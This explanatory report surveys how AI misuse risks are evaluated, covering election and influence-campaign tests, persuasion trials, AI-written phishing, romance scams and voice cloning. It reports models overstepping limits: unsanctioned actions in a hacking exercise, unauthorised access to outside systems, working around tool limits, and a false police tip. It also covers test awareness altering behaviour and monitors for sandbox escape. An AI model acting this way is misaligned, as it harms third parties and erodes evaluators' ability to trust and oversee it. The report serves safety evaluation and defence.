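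Other tests concern voters who ask a chatbot for information. Before each launch, Anthropic measures whether Claude treats opposing political views with equal care. A model that defended one position at length and gave the other a single sentence would score badly. Opus 4.7 scored 95% and Sonnet 4.6 scored 96%. Anthropic has published the method and data, so outsiders can repeat the test. A high score does not show that the answers are accurate, because two equally thorough answers can both be wrong.

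The other test used more than 600 prompts about the US midterms to see whether Claude would search the web for current information. Opus 4.7 searched 92% of the time and Sonnet 4.6 95%. Searching helps Claude answer questions about new candidates and changed dates, but it can also bring in planted stories such as Storm-1516's. A better test would score the final answer against verified facts and include questions about false stories circulating at the time.

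### Agents in a closed environment

Besides writing content, someone running an influence operation has to set up personas, schedule posts, respond to critics and adapt when a platform removes accounts. In agent tests, evaluators give the model a goal and tools for these jobs, and score how many tasks it completes.

Anthropic ran its first test of this kind before it launched Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 in spring 2026. *Agentic Influence Campaigns*, a summary of the test in the Mythos Preview system card, describes a simulated social media platform with moderation and counter-engagement that hinder the campaign. One of the two scenarios was voter suppression through astroturfing, in which fake accounts pose as a grassroots movement. The testers used a "helpful-only" model, a version with less training to refuse harmful requests.

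Anthropic uses the helpful-only version to separate a model's ability from its willingness. With safeguards and normal training in place, its latest models refused nearly every task. Without them, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 were the only models tested that completed more than half the tasks, and Anthropic concluded that both would still need substantial human direction. The refusals are the relevant result for a contractor with an ordinary account. The completion results are a better guide to what could happen if the safeguards failed or if somebody released an equally capable open-weight model.

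"More than half" is hard to interpret because the steps of a campaign depend on one another. If an agent succeeds at each of eight steps 80% of the time and cannot recover from a failure, it finishes the whole campaign only about 17% of the time. But if the contractor's four staff repair each failure, the agent still completes most of the steps, and the campaign may need one person instead of four. So an evaluator should also compare matched teams with and without the agent to measure how many hours of human work it saves.

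The simulated platform is the weakest part of such a test. The share of posts its moderation catches depends on how the developer built it, and a developer that doesn't run a platform can only guess at how real moderators work. Completing a task also doesn't mean that anybody would have believed the posts. Researchers can add simulated audiences, but they have to validate these too.

The results also go out of date quickly. Anthropic has since released Mythos 5, 5.1 and 5.2, which may need less direction than last spring's models. The company has kept the test, which appears in the Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 cards. The commentary *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) also has a section on it.

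### When the model recognises the test

A model that can tell it is being tested may behave differently than it otherwise would. A fake social network with a few dozen tidy accounts and a request to suppress votes probably looks a lot like a test.

In its automated audits of Mythos 5.2's behaviour, Anthropic looked for signs that the model's awareness of being tested affected its choices. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal states went through each transcript, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the readings connected awareness of the test to a concrete choice the model made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of transcripts reached that score, up from 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5.

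The post's main criticism, which is fair, is that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of how much, or in which direction, the awareness changed the model's behaviour. If a model refuses more often when it suspects a test, its refusal score is too high. If it tries less hard, its ability score is too low, and a developer could wrongly conclude that the model can't run a campaign. The audits were not election tests, so the 43% figure does not apply directly to such tests. Developers could measure the effect by running matched versions of an election test, one that is obviously a test and one built to look like ordinary use.

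### Sealed or live internet access

Connecting agent tests to the real internet, the obvious way to make them more realistic, went wrong several times in 2026.

In August the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, disclosed that Claude Mythos 5 had gone beyond the limits of a hacking exercise. The model's task was to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. It ran without its usual cyber safeguards, and AISI had deliberately left internet access on, as was then its standard practice. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. AISI no longer leaves internet access on by default.

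A test meant to be isolated can also give a model access to real systems by mistake. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. An initial search of about 141,000 transcripts found three of the cases but missed a batch containing the fourth. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found nothing else as serious.

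Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) reports that, in more ordinary work, Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, accessed data that required a token or a fee, and worked around limits in its page-fetching tool. Some of the websites involved belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic judged that the behaviour had minimal real-world impact and was much less severe than the earlier hacking incidents.

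Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) recounts that Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, was assigned to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen webpages. On a page about an unsolved murder, it wrote in a police tip form that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near the scene, although the page contained no description. The model's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but they did not prohibit submitting forms.

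Philadelphia police said that the tip, dated 18 July, had been flagged as spam and never reached an investigator. They called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". The damage was small, but the test put a false statement that nobody had requested into a public institution's records. This happened because the instructions didn't cover the form, and it didn't require a powerful model. A test that repeated the mistake thousands of times could make real tips hard to find.

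Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic then turned off live internet access for all internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would "reliably catch behaviors like these". Anthropic had already added a classifier over the summer. According to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the classifier watches for a model probing or escaping its test environment, or unexpectedly getting internet access. When it flags an attempt, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. This is much better than searching transcripts afterwards, because a company can't take back a tip once it has been sent. But a system that looks for escapes could easily miss a model that uses permitted access to fill in an ordinary form.

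Sealing the environment has little effect on refusal tests and benchmarks such as DarkBench, which need no internet access. Agent tests lose some realism, because real websites change, break and contain surprises that test builders would not think to include. Developers can recover some of that realism by using saved copies of real sites, or by giving the model live access to read pages while holding every outgoing message until a person approves it. Live access is slower and needs strict technical limits, since Claude has already worked around some restrictions.

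Live access to a platform is not a good way to test a model for influence operations, because a realistic test would mean posting false stories to real voters who hadn't agreed to take part. It would be more useful for the platform to let the developer test its agents on a private copy of the service, with the real moderation systems running and no members of the public present.

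## Measuring persuasion and manipulation with human participants

Developers can use internal tests to count how often a model uses manipulative tactics, but measuring whether it changes people's minds requires human participants. The standard method is a randomised experiment, which randomly assigns participants to talk to the model or not. The groups otherwise differ only by chance, so if their later beliefs differ by more than chance can explain, the difference can be attributed to talking to the model.

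### The steps of a trial

Akbulut and colleagues ran nine of these experiments on Gemini 3 Pro, covering public policy, finance and health in the UK, the US and India. Their finance task went like this:

1. Recruit participants. The researchers hired people through crowd-working sites, which pay for short online tasks, and told them they were testing an AI investment platform.
2. Measure belief. Each participant divided an imaginary sum ($1,000 in the US) between a steady fund and a risky one.
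3. Assign groups at random. About a third of participants got a model with orders to manipulate them towards a hidden goal (explicit steering), and another third got one with only the goal (non-explicit steering). The rest were the control group and got no AI.
4. Hold the conversation. The AI groups exchanged at least five rounds of messages with the model. The control group turned over six cards of analysts' opinions, which also favoured one fund.
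5. Measure belief and behaviour. Participants divided the money again. The researchers then offered them a talk with a financial adviser and a chance to stake a small bonus on their chosen strategy.
6. Debrief. A video, a text and a compulsory quiz made sure that participants knew what had been invented.
7. Follow up. Researchers can ask the same questions weeks later to see what has lasted. Akbulut and colleagues report no follow-up.

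Debriefing conflicts with the follow-up, because a good debriefing undoes the belief that the follow-up is meant to track. But postponing the debriefing leaves participants misinformed for weeks, which may be tolerable for an opinion about farm subsidies but is hard to defend for a false belief about medicine.

The measured effect depends on the control group, just as it depended on the choice of comparison in the election scenario. If the control group gets one-sided cards, the study measures what a conversation with the model adds to ordinary one-sided material, which is close to marginal risk. If the control group sees nothing relevant, the study measures the model's total effect, which is usually larger. Results from the two designs shouldn't be ranked against each other.

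### Effects by domain and country

Akbulut and colleagues measured belief change in two ways. For participants who were neutral or already leaned towards the model's side, a belief counted as strengthened if it moved at least halfway from its starting point to the end of the scale. For participants who leaned the other way, a belief counted as switched if it crossed the midpoint.

The table gives odds ratios, meaning the odds of an outcome in an AI group divided by the odds in the card group. A ratio of 1 means no difference. Each cell gives the ratio for explicit steering first, then the ratio for non-explicit steering. An asterisk marks ratios whose 95% confidence interval excludes 1.

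| Outcome | Public policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief strengthened | 1.46* / 1.39* | 4.76* / 3.53* | 1.04 / 0.73* |
| Switched sides | 2.10* / 1.83* | 3.44* / 3.05* | 1.42* / 0.79 |
| Signed a petition or asked for advice | 1.34* / 1.25* | 1.20 / 1.16 | 1.07 / 1.05 |
| Gave up or staked bonus money | 1.25 / 1.25 | 1.52* / 1.38* | 1.16 / 1.02 |

Odds ratios can make these effects look larger than the differences in percentages. In finance, 49% of the explicit-steering group strengthened their belief, against 17% of the card group. The odds ratio is nearly five, but the percentage is about three times as high. Behaviour changed less than belief. On public policy, about 40% of the explicit-steering group agreed to sign a petition, against 34% of the card group. In the same groups, 15% and 12% gave up bonus money for a donation, a difference that could be due to chance.

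The researchers conclude that the model was most effective in finance and least effective in health. For strengthened beliefs, though, much of this contrast comes from differences in how well the cards worked. With explicit steering, the model strengthened beliefs least often in finance, in 49% of the relevant participants, compared with 56% in public policy and 59% in health. The rates in the card groups were 17% in finance, 47% in public policy and 58% in health. The researchers acknowledge that the health cards worked unusually well, perhaps because they looked like reviews from other users. The evidence for finance is stronger on switching sides, where the model moved 65% of opposed participants, compared with 55% in health and 49% in public policy.

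Some of the behavioural measures are also doubtful signs of harm. For example, asking to see a professional adviser may be the best thing a manipulated investor can do.

Indian participants differed significantly from British or American ones in 22 of 24 comparisons. In public policy and health, they were more willing to take action or commit money, although fewer of them strengthened their beliefs. But these comparisons pool the AI groups with the card group, so they don't show whether the model was more or less manipulative in India, and the paper gives no odds ratios for separate countries. Indian participants responded differently to the experiment as a whole, which could reflect how they use rating scales or what the bonus was worth to them.

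Dividing the 10,101 participants among three domains, three countries and three groups leaves roughly 280 to 450 people in each combination, and each belief measure uses only about half of them. A developer that wants to know whether its model is especially persuasive in one country would need a much larger study there.

### Why more tactics did not mean more influence

To measure the model's propensity to manipulate, Akbulut and colleagues had an AI judge check its replies about public policy for eight manipulative tactics, including appeals to fear or guilt, false urgency and attempts to make the participant doubt other sources. The judge found at least one tactic in 30.3% of replies under explicit steering and 8.8% under non-explicit steering, but participants in the two conditions did not differ significantly on any of the four policy outcomes.

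One possible reason is that some tactics backfire. Participants were less likely to move towards the model's position when it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely when it blamed an out-group or cast doubt on the participants' surroundings. These are only correlations, and the researchers did not correct them for the number of tests. The model may also have appealed to fear because a participant was already resisting.

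A second reason is that the efficacy measure counts every change of belief, including changes produced by good arguments. The model under non-explicit steering may have persuaded people with facts. If a developer trained a model to use sound reasons instead of guilt trips, its efficacy score could stay the same while the harm fell.

The judge was about 95% accurate on clear examples but only 57% accurate on a set of difficult ones, and random errors in its count weaken any measured relationship with outcomes. A cleaner experiment would randomise the tactics, for example by giving one group an argument with an appeal to fear and another the same argument without it.

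The researchers also ran conversations in which a second AI model played the participant. In these conversations, manipulative tactics appeared in 64.5% of replies under explicit steering and 22.3% under non-explicit steering, more than twice the rates with real people. Akbulut and colleagues attribute the gap to differences in how real and simulated participants interact. A developer that relied on the simulated conversations would therefore have overestimated even propensity, which in-house tests are supposed to measure well.

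### What makes a model persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) is the largest study of the causes of AI persuasion. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults each discussed one of 707 political positions with one of 19 models. They rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared them with people who had no persuasive conversation. Participants could stop after two turns and still be paid, but the average conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes.

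Conversation itself made a difference. A 200-word message written by GPT-4o moved readers by 6.1 points, and a conversation with the same model moved them by about nine. For GPT-4.5, the figures were 6.9 and 10.5 points. The researchers then compared several ways to make a model more persuasive:

| Change | Extra persuasion, in points |
|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power in training | 1.6 |
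| Personal information about the participant | 0.4 |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| A second model that picks the most persuasive reply (open-weight models) | 2.3 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o in place of an older one | 3.5 |

The small effect of personalisation is surprising, because much of the worry about AI propaganda concerns messages tailored to each voter. The effect of the second model matters more for misuse. The researchers trained this model to predict belief change and used it to choose among at least 12 candidate replies at each turn. It raised the effect of an open-weight model small enough to run on a laptop from about six points to about nine, at least matching the 2024 version of GPT-4o. A contractor with modest skills could do something similar.

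Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the amount of information in a conversation explains 44% of the variation in persuasive effect across all the conditions they tested. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. When instructed to use facts, the newer version of GPT-4o made more than 25 such claims per conversation.

The researchers rated 81% of the claims as accurate overall, using a model with web search that they validated against professional fact-checkers. For the newer GPT-4o, the share fell from 78% under other instructions to 62% when the model was told to use facts. When the researchers combined the most persuasive settings, they estimated an average effect of 15.9 points, or 26.1 among people who had initially disagreed, and 30% of the claims were inaccurate.

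The falsehoods don't seem to be what persuaded people. When the researchers told a model to make up facts in one test, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. David Rand, one of the researchers, told Science News in *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth". Models pressed for more and more facts may make false claims because they run out of true ones.

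When a model makes 25 claims in a nine-minute conversation, participants cannot check them all, which makes it harder to distinguish persuasion from manipulation. The conversation looks like rational persuasion because it is full of evidence, but rational persuasion is supposed to survive scrutiny. Evaluators should therefore check the model's claims as well as measure how much participants' views change.

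In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Nature, 2025), Lin, Czarnek and colleagues randomly assigned participants to talk with a model that argued for one of the two leading candidates in the 2024 US presidential election or the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. A fourth experiment concerned a Massachusetts ballot measure on legalising psychedelics. The conversations lasted only three to five rounds, but Lin and colleagues found larger effects on candidate preference than video adverts typically have. According to Scimex's *Can AI chatbots be used to influence voters?*, the model seemed to work best on people who initially opposed its candidate.

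These models also relied mainly on factual claims and evidence, some of it wrong even though they were instructed to be truthful. In all three countries, models arguing for right-wing candidates made a greater number of inaccurate claims than models arguing for their opponents. A company that tested its model arguing for only one side of an election would therefore get a misleading accuracy figure.

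Comparing a chatbot with adverts from earlier studies is risky because the participants and settings differ. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, compared the two within one experiment, part of two studies with 19,145 participants. AI conversations raised support for letting illegal immigrants qualify for in-state college tuition by 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a campaign video.

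The researchers had planned a second direct comparison, on the minimum wage, but the video appeared as a blank page. They used an estimate from an earlier study instead, so the direct evidence covers only one issue. The video also lasted a minute at most, while the median chatbot wrote 614 words. Some of the chatbots' advantage may come from giving people more to consider.

Chen and colleagues also tested newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, Gemini 3 and Grok 4. Claude had the largest average effect and Grok the smallest. On the minimum wage, where the estimates are most precise, Claude's effect was 16.7 points and Grok's was 10.7. All these models date from 2025, and their developers have since replaced them.

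Unlike Hackenburg and colleagues, Chen and colleagues found no overall benefit from telling models to provide information, even though they used the same instruction. It seemed to help Claude and Grok slightly, but it cut GPT-5's effect from 20.4 points to 11.0. Conversations with more sources and numbers did not produce larger shifts, but those that urged a concrete step, such as calling a state representative, did. This second finding is a correlation, and a model may be more likely to suggest action to someone who is already being persuaded. The safest conclusion is that the best instruction for one model can be a poor one for another, so an evaluator who tries a single prompt may badly underestimate how persuasive a model can be.

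### Whether effects last and spread

Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again a month after the first experiment and found that 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained, so a nine-point shift had shrunk to between three and four points. Lin and colleagues found that roughly a third of the effect persisted after more than a month. The remaining effect could still matter if the conversation takes place a few weeks before a vote.

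A newer study, *When LLMs Manipulate* (Asif, Rosales Laguan and colleagues, October 2026), tries to measure both persistence and social spread. The researchers gave 120 people 12 tasks with AI advice. Some of the advice invoked experts, urgency, majority opinion or the common good, and some was neutral. They combined compliance, trust and emotional reaction into a vulnerability score from 0 to 1. Advice that invoked authority scored 0.58, and neutral advice scored 0.22. A week later, the effect of authority had a persistence score of 0.61.

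The study's design supports little of this. Participants came from academic mailing lists and online professional communities, and about a third had a background in computer science. All of them saw every kind of advice in one sitting of about 40 minutes, so it is hard to attribute a general change in trust a week later to any one kind. The neutral advice also scored 0.32 for persistence, although it contained no manipulation that could persist. The persistent effect of manipulation is therefore at most 0.29, the difference between the scores for manipulative and neutral advice.

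Another problem is that the vulnerability score includes emotional reaction, so a frightening message can raise it without changing anyone's decision. The paper doesn't report compliance separately. The statistics also contain an error, since the paper reports that the type of advice explained 41% of the relevant variation, but the published test result implies about 19%.

The evidence that manipulation spreads from person to person is weaker still, although the idea is plausible. Participants read and commented on anonymised accounts of earlier participants' decisions, and Asif and colleagues estimated influence from the weights of a statistical model. They don't report randomising which accounts people read. A convincing test would randomly assign many readers to accounts from people who had received either manipulative or neutral advice, then compare the readers' own decisions.

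### How many people a trial needs

Small effects require large samples because people's opinions vary so much to begin with. For two equal groups, the number needed in each is about

n = 15.7 × (standard deviation ÷ smallest effect of interest)²

Suppose an evaluator wants to detect a shift of two points on a 100-point scale, and answers have a standard deviation (a measure of how widely they are spread) of 30. Each group then needs about 3,500 people (15.7 × 30² / 2²). The factor 15.7 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real shift of that size at the 5% significance level.

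Measuring beliefs beforehand can greatly reduce the number of participants needed. Most of the spread in final answers comes from differences that existed before the experiment, and the analysis can remove the part that prior beliefs predict. If this cuts the standard deviation to 15, each group needs only about 880 people, a quarter as many as before, because the required sample size is proportional to the square of the standard deviation. This requires a correlation of about 0.87 between answers before and after, which is realistic for a settled opinion over one session.

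The correlation would probably be much lower for the invented bribery story in the contractor's campaign. Voters who have never heard the story have no settled belief about it, so their answers to a prior question would predict little about their later answers. Asking about bribery in advance could also plant the idea in the control group.

Follow-ups need larger samples. If 40% of a two-point effect survives for a month, the researchers must detect a difference of 0.8 points. Even with the smaller standard deviation, that takes about 5,500 people per group. If 30% of participants don't return, each group must start with nearly 7,900. The researchers also have to check that similar people dropped out of each group. If those who disliked the chatbot leave, it will look more persuasive than it was.

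Comparing effects between countries takes even more people. To detect a two-point difference between the model's effects in India and the UK, a study needs about 1,800 people in each of four groups, even with the smaller standard deviation. The total, about 7,200, is four times the number needed to measure a two-point effect in one country.

### From the experiment to ordinary life

Paying participants to read political messages almost certainly exaggerates the messages' persuasive effect. Participants read a message because they are paid to, while someone scrolling on a phone may give it a second or two. Hackenburg and colleagues adjusted their sample to match the British population by age, sex and education, and the results barely changed, but this adjustment can't correct for everyone in the sample having agreed to read for money.

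Forced exposure also makes trials overstate real-world effects, often by more. Suppose a conversation moves participants by eight points, but only one in 20 people would agree to have it outside the experiment. If those people are as persuadable as the participants, the average effect across everyone invited is 0.4 points. Hackenburg and colleagues call people's willingness to sustain such conversations a critical bottleneck. Researchers could measure it by inviting a random half of the sample to talk to the chatbot, letting people decline, and comparing everyone invited with everyone not invited. Detecting a 0.4-point effect would take about 22,000 people per group under the more favourable assumption above, which helps explain why most trials assign the conversation.

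Disclosure probably biases results the other way. Nature Asia (2025) points out that participants in the election experiments knew the AI would try to persuade them. People who expect persuasion can resist it to some extent, but a fake local student on social media gives no such warning. The bias isn't certain, because some people may trust a machine more than a partisan stranger. Akbulut and colleagues avoided part of the problem by telling participants they were talking to AI but hiding the model's goal. Hiding the AI as well, as researchers did in an experiment on Reddit, raises serious questions about consent.

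Limiting trials to mild harms could bias results in either direction. Someone deciding what to do with a one-dollar bonus has little reason to think hard, so the model may seem more effective than it would be if that person's savings were at stake. But ethics boards rule out the threats, false identities and sustained pressure that a real fraudster would use, which may make the model seem less effective. These trials are therefore a poor guide to losses from scams, for which researchers have designed separate experiments.

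How replacing a feed with a single conversation affects the result depends on what the evaluator wants to know. For the contractor's 200 fake accounts, conversation trials probably overestimate the effect of each exposure, because voters would see short posts among rival messages and friends' photographs. The six-point effect of GPT-4o's 200-word message is a closer match than the nine-point effect of its conversations, but even that comes from paid readers who answered immediately afterwards. If voters saw the bribery story every day for ten weeks, the repetition could partly make up the difference.

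Measuring the effect of one conversation may underestimate how much a chatbot persuades people who consult it regularly. They start the exchange themselves, often because they want advice, and may come to trust the model over months. None of these trials observed such a relationship. A developer could study it by recruiting volunteers who already use its chatbot, randomly varying how the model handles political questions within safe limits, and measuring the volunteers' beliefs for several months.

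## Measuring AI-assisted fraud, phishing and impersonation

Because a scam needs to fool only one person, view counts are a poor guide to the harm. Evaluators have to measure how often a message or conversation works on its recipient, what it costs to produce, and how many people it reaches. Experiments can measure how often it works and roughly estimate its cost, but only the scammers and the companies that carry their messages know how many people it reaches.

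The simplest way to estimate total loss is to multiply the number of people reached by the share who lose money and the average loss per victim. This calculation leaves out the cost of running a campaign, which determines whether the campaign is worth running and how large it can get.

### Why volume can matter more than quality

If one scam message in 10,000 earns $500, each message is worth five cents on average. The campaign then makes money if each message costs one cent and loses money if each costs a dollar. The table shows the result for a million messages.

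| Cost per message | Success rate | Victims | Income | Profit or loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 1 in 10,000 | 100 | $50,000 | −$950,000 |
| $1 | 2 in 10,000 | 200 | $100,000 | −$900,000 |
| 1 cent | 1 in 10,000 | 100 | $50,000 | +$40,000 |
| 1 cent | 1 in 20,000 | 50 | $25,000 | +$15,000 |

The expensive campaign would have to work on one person in 500 to break even, and it would still lose money if its success rate doubled. The cheap campaign makes a profit even when its messages are half as convincing. A scammer who expected to lose money would never launch the expensive campaign, so the fall in cost creates victims who would not otherwise have been defrauded.

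Generative AI lowers the cost of writing a message for one recipient and carrying on a conversation with them, which used to require a person. It saves little on scams that send the same email to a million addresses, because that cost next to nothing long before generative AI. Scammers also still have to get past spam filters and find accounts to receive the money.

### Trials of phishing emails

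Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, tested spear phishing, which tailors each message to its target. They recruited 101 people, mostly through universities, telling them the study involved targeted marketing emails. An ethics board had reviewed this deception, and the researchers explained it to participants afterwards. They randomly assigned each person one of four kinds of email and recorded who clicked the link. The click rate was 12% for an ordinary scam email, 54% for both expert-written and AI-written emails, and 56% for AI-written emails that a person had checked.

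Each group had only about 25 people, so the margin of error on each of the three higher rates is more than 20 percentage points either way. The matching rates therefore don't establish that AI was as good as the experts. The experts also sent one email to everyone in their group, while the AI tailored each email to its recipient.

The evidence on cost is stronger. Researching a target and writing the email by hand took 34 minutes on average, while the AI did both for about four cents. To estimate profits, Heiding and colleagues had to assume that a successful scam brings in $136. Nobody had measured how often clicks lead to income in scams, so they used rates from legitimate marketing. An AI system would recover its development cost after about 2,900 targets at the highest rate they considered (7.9%) and about 54,000 at the lowest (0.6%), a nineteenfold difference.

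In a later, much larger trial, *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) sent emails to 7,741 staff at a German university as part of its phishing training. The university's administration and staff council approved the training, and employees could not opt out. A briefing a week earlier had made them more wary, which probably reduced the number of clicks.

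| Email | Number sent | Clicked | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised by AI | 3,310 | 10.0% | Under 3 cents each |
| Personalised by a phishing researcher | 100 | 24.2% | 7 minutes each |
| Generic, written by AI | 2,165 | 3.7% | One text for everyone |
| Generic, written by a person | 2,166 | 4.1% | One text for everyone |

Czybik and colleagues probably overestimate the effect of AI personalisation when they conclude that it almost triples the click rate. The personalised emails went only to staff with some public information online, while most of the generic ones went to staff without any. Among the roughly 600 people who had public information but got a generic email, about 5% clicked on the human-written version and 7% on the AI-written one. The click rate for personalised emails was 1.5 to 2 times as high. Part of this difference may come from the emails' topics, since the human-written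 generic email was a password-reset request much like those in earlier training.

The human researcher clearly wrote better emails than the AI. But at the average US wage that Heiding and colleagues used, $34.55 an hour, seven minutes of work costs about $4, or roughly $17 per click, compared with about 30 cents per click for the AI. Even at the average Russian wage, which they used for a scammer abroad, the human's clicks would cost about $2.60 each. The AI system ran on small open-weight models and a single graphics card, where no developer could monitor it.

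Czybik and colleagues had the emails bypass the university's spam filter so they could measure how people reacted. When they ran the emails through the filter, it flagged one of 3,949. Heiding and colleagues had better results when they asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 Anthropic model, to judge whether emails were suspicious. It caught 97% of 363 phishing emails and wrongly flagged none of 18 legitimate ones. Eighteen is far too few, because a filter that blocked one legitimate email in 20, which is too many for practical use, would still flag none of 18 about 40% of the time.

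Older people are a frequent target of fraud. *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (Heiding and Lermen, 2025) describes a phishing test run with Reuters journalists, who also reported on it. The test recruited 108 volunteers through two seniors' organisations in California for a study on email behaviour and sent them 268 phishing emails written by commercial AI models. Twelve volunteers (11%) clicked, a rate of 4.5% per email. Eight of them clicked on emails written by Meta's models, but twelve clicks are too few to rank the models. The results show that AI-written phishing can work on older people, but the test included no human-written emails, so it doesn't show whether AI-written ones work better.

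Heiding and Lermen call the twelve "compromised", although they had only opened a page that explained the study. One of them, an 85-year-old retired physician, said he had recently almost lost money in a real scam, but his bank declined the payment. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026) gives an idea of how many people click but stop before losing anything. An employer sent its staff 192,840 simulated phishing emails between 2016 and 2020, and 12.5% led to a click. Where the scam went on to ask for login details, 3.0% led to someone entering them.

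Those emails predate ChatGPT, yet they got more clicks than the AI-personalised ones at the German university. Differences in staff, training and subject matter can easily outweigh the effect of AI, so evaluators should compare click rates only within a single trial. People's opinions of an email are even weaker evidence. Readers in *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) found AI-written emails less suspicious the more personal they were, but people asked to rate suspiciousness are already looking for it.

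### Scams that take weeks

In a romance-baiting scam, the scammer befriends or courts someone online for weeks and then steers them into a fake investment. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan et al., 2025) tested whether AI could do the befriending. For seven days, 22 participants exchanged text messages with two partners, one human and one an AI agent, believing both were human. On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app. When the AI asked, 46% agreed, compared with 18% when the human asked. Participants also reported trusting the AI more. An ethics board had approved the deception, and the researchers monitored the chats for signs of distress and told participants the truth at the end.

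The percentages represent about ten people versus four. The partners also recommended different apps, a productivity tool and a puzzle game, which may explain some of the gap. The human partners were university staff with six hours of training, and an experienced scammer might well have done better. The trial also cannot show how many strangers would have answered a first message, because the researchers asked participants to spend at least 15 minutes a day with each partner.

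Gressel and colleagues also tested whether three widely used moderation tools could recognise scam conversations. Meta's Llama Guard 3 flagged 98% of simulated tax scams, but none of the tools correctly flagged any romance-baiting dialogues. The few flags they raised in those dialogues were for innocent remarks. Romance-baiting scams begin with weeks of friendly conversation, which would also make them hard to detect with a refusal test.

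The most informative part of Gressel and colleagues' study may be its interviews with 145 people who had worked inside scam operations, most of them trafficking victims. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff only found targets and won their trust. All 34 insiders interviewed from late 2024 onwards said their operation used ChatGPT every day, mainly to polish messages, translate them and draft replies. A minority described trials in which one worker used AI to hold several conversations at once. Nobody described a fully automated scam, and insiders said trafficked workers still cost less than AI. The researchers expect falling prices to change that.

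The syndicate's senior staff take over when it is time to ask for money. If AI doubled the number of targets who reached that point, losses would not double unless the syndicate also found more staff to close the deals. An evaluator who multiplied the trial's 46% by the number of messages AI can send would miss this limit.

### Cloned voices

Most research on voice cloning tests whether people can recognise a fake, which is easier to study than whether they would follow its instructions. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) cloned 220 voices and played clips to 604 listeners. When listeners heard a real recording paired with a clone of the same speaker, they thought both were the same person about 80% of the time, compared with about 10% for recordings of two different people with similar voices. When asked whether a voice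 was AI-generated, listeners correctly identified 61% of the clones and 67% of the real voices.

These figures don't measure how often scams succeed. The clips lasted about five seconds on average, and listeners did better with longer ones. The listeners had also never met the speakers. A parent may notice that something is wrong with a child's cloned voice, or may be too frightened to think about it.

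*Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people could distinguish synthetic voices from human ones reading the opening lines of scam calls. The 22 listeners correctly classified only 37.5% of 16 clips, below the roughly 50% expected from guessing. The study used just two synthetic voices and two human readers, and the humans may have sounded unnatural because they had to read out scripted hesitations. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (Lavan, Irvine and colleagues, 2025) found that AI voices did not seem more human than real ones.

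*On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* (2024) describes an experiment using *ViKing*, an AI calling system built for research. Participants played company employees who held invented confidential information and answered calls without knowing that the callers were AI. The researchers gave each of four groups a stronger warning about unfamiliar callers than the last. This is a good way to test whether warnings help, but participants had nothing to lose by revealing invented information.

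None of these trials compared a cloned voice with a human impersonator, and evaluators need that comparison to estimate marginal risk. A bank could run such a trial with customers who agree to receive test calls at some point over several months. Some would get a call in a relative's cloned voice, used with that relative's permission, and others would get a call from an actor impersonating the relative. The caller would make a harmless request, and the bank would record how many customers in each group called the relative back to check.

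### Reading the fraud statistics

Americans aged 60 and over reported losing nearly $4.9 billion to online fraud in 2024, according to FBI figures that Heiding and Lermen cite. The average loss among the approximately 147,000 victims was about $33,000, more than 200 times the $136 that Heiding and colleagues assumed for a successful phishing email. The FBI total includes other kinds of fraud, such as investment scams, and people often don't report small losses. Multiplying the reported average by an estimated number of victims could therefore greatly overstate losses. The FBI total may also be too low, since many victims don't report the fraud.

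Rising totals are even harder to interpret. Phishing reports to the FBI grew from about 115,000 in 2019 to 300,000 in 2023, but ChatGPT wasn't released until November 2022, so AI chatbots can't have caused the changes in most of that period. Shopping and banking moved online during the pandemic, and so did criminals. The number of reports also depends on how many victims know where to complain and still expect to get help.

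Asking victims whether the scammer used AI would not solve the problem. Many can't tell, as the listening tests suggest, and a scam that involves AI might have succeeded without it. Suppose investigators find that scams involving AI cost victims $60 million in a year. If nine tenths of those losses would have happened anyway, AI added $6 million, but the investigators would report the same $60 million if none of the losses would have happened without AI.

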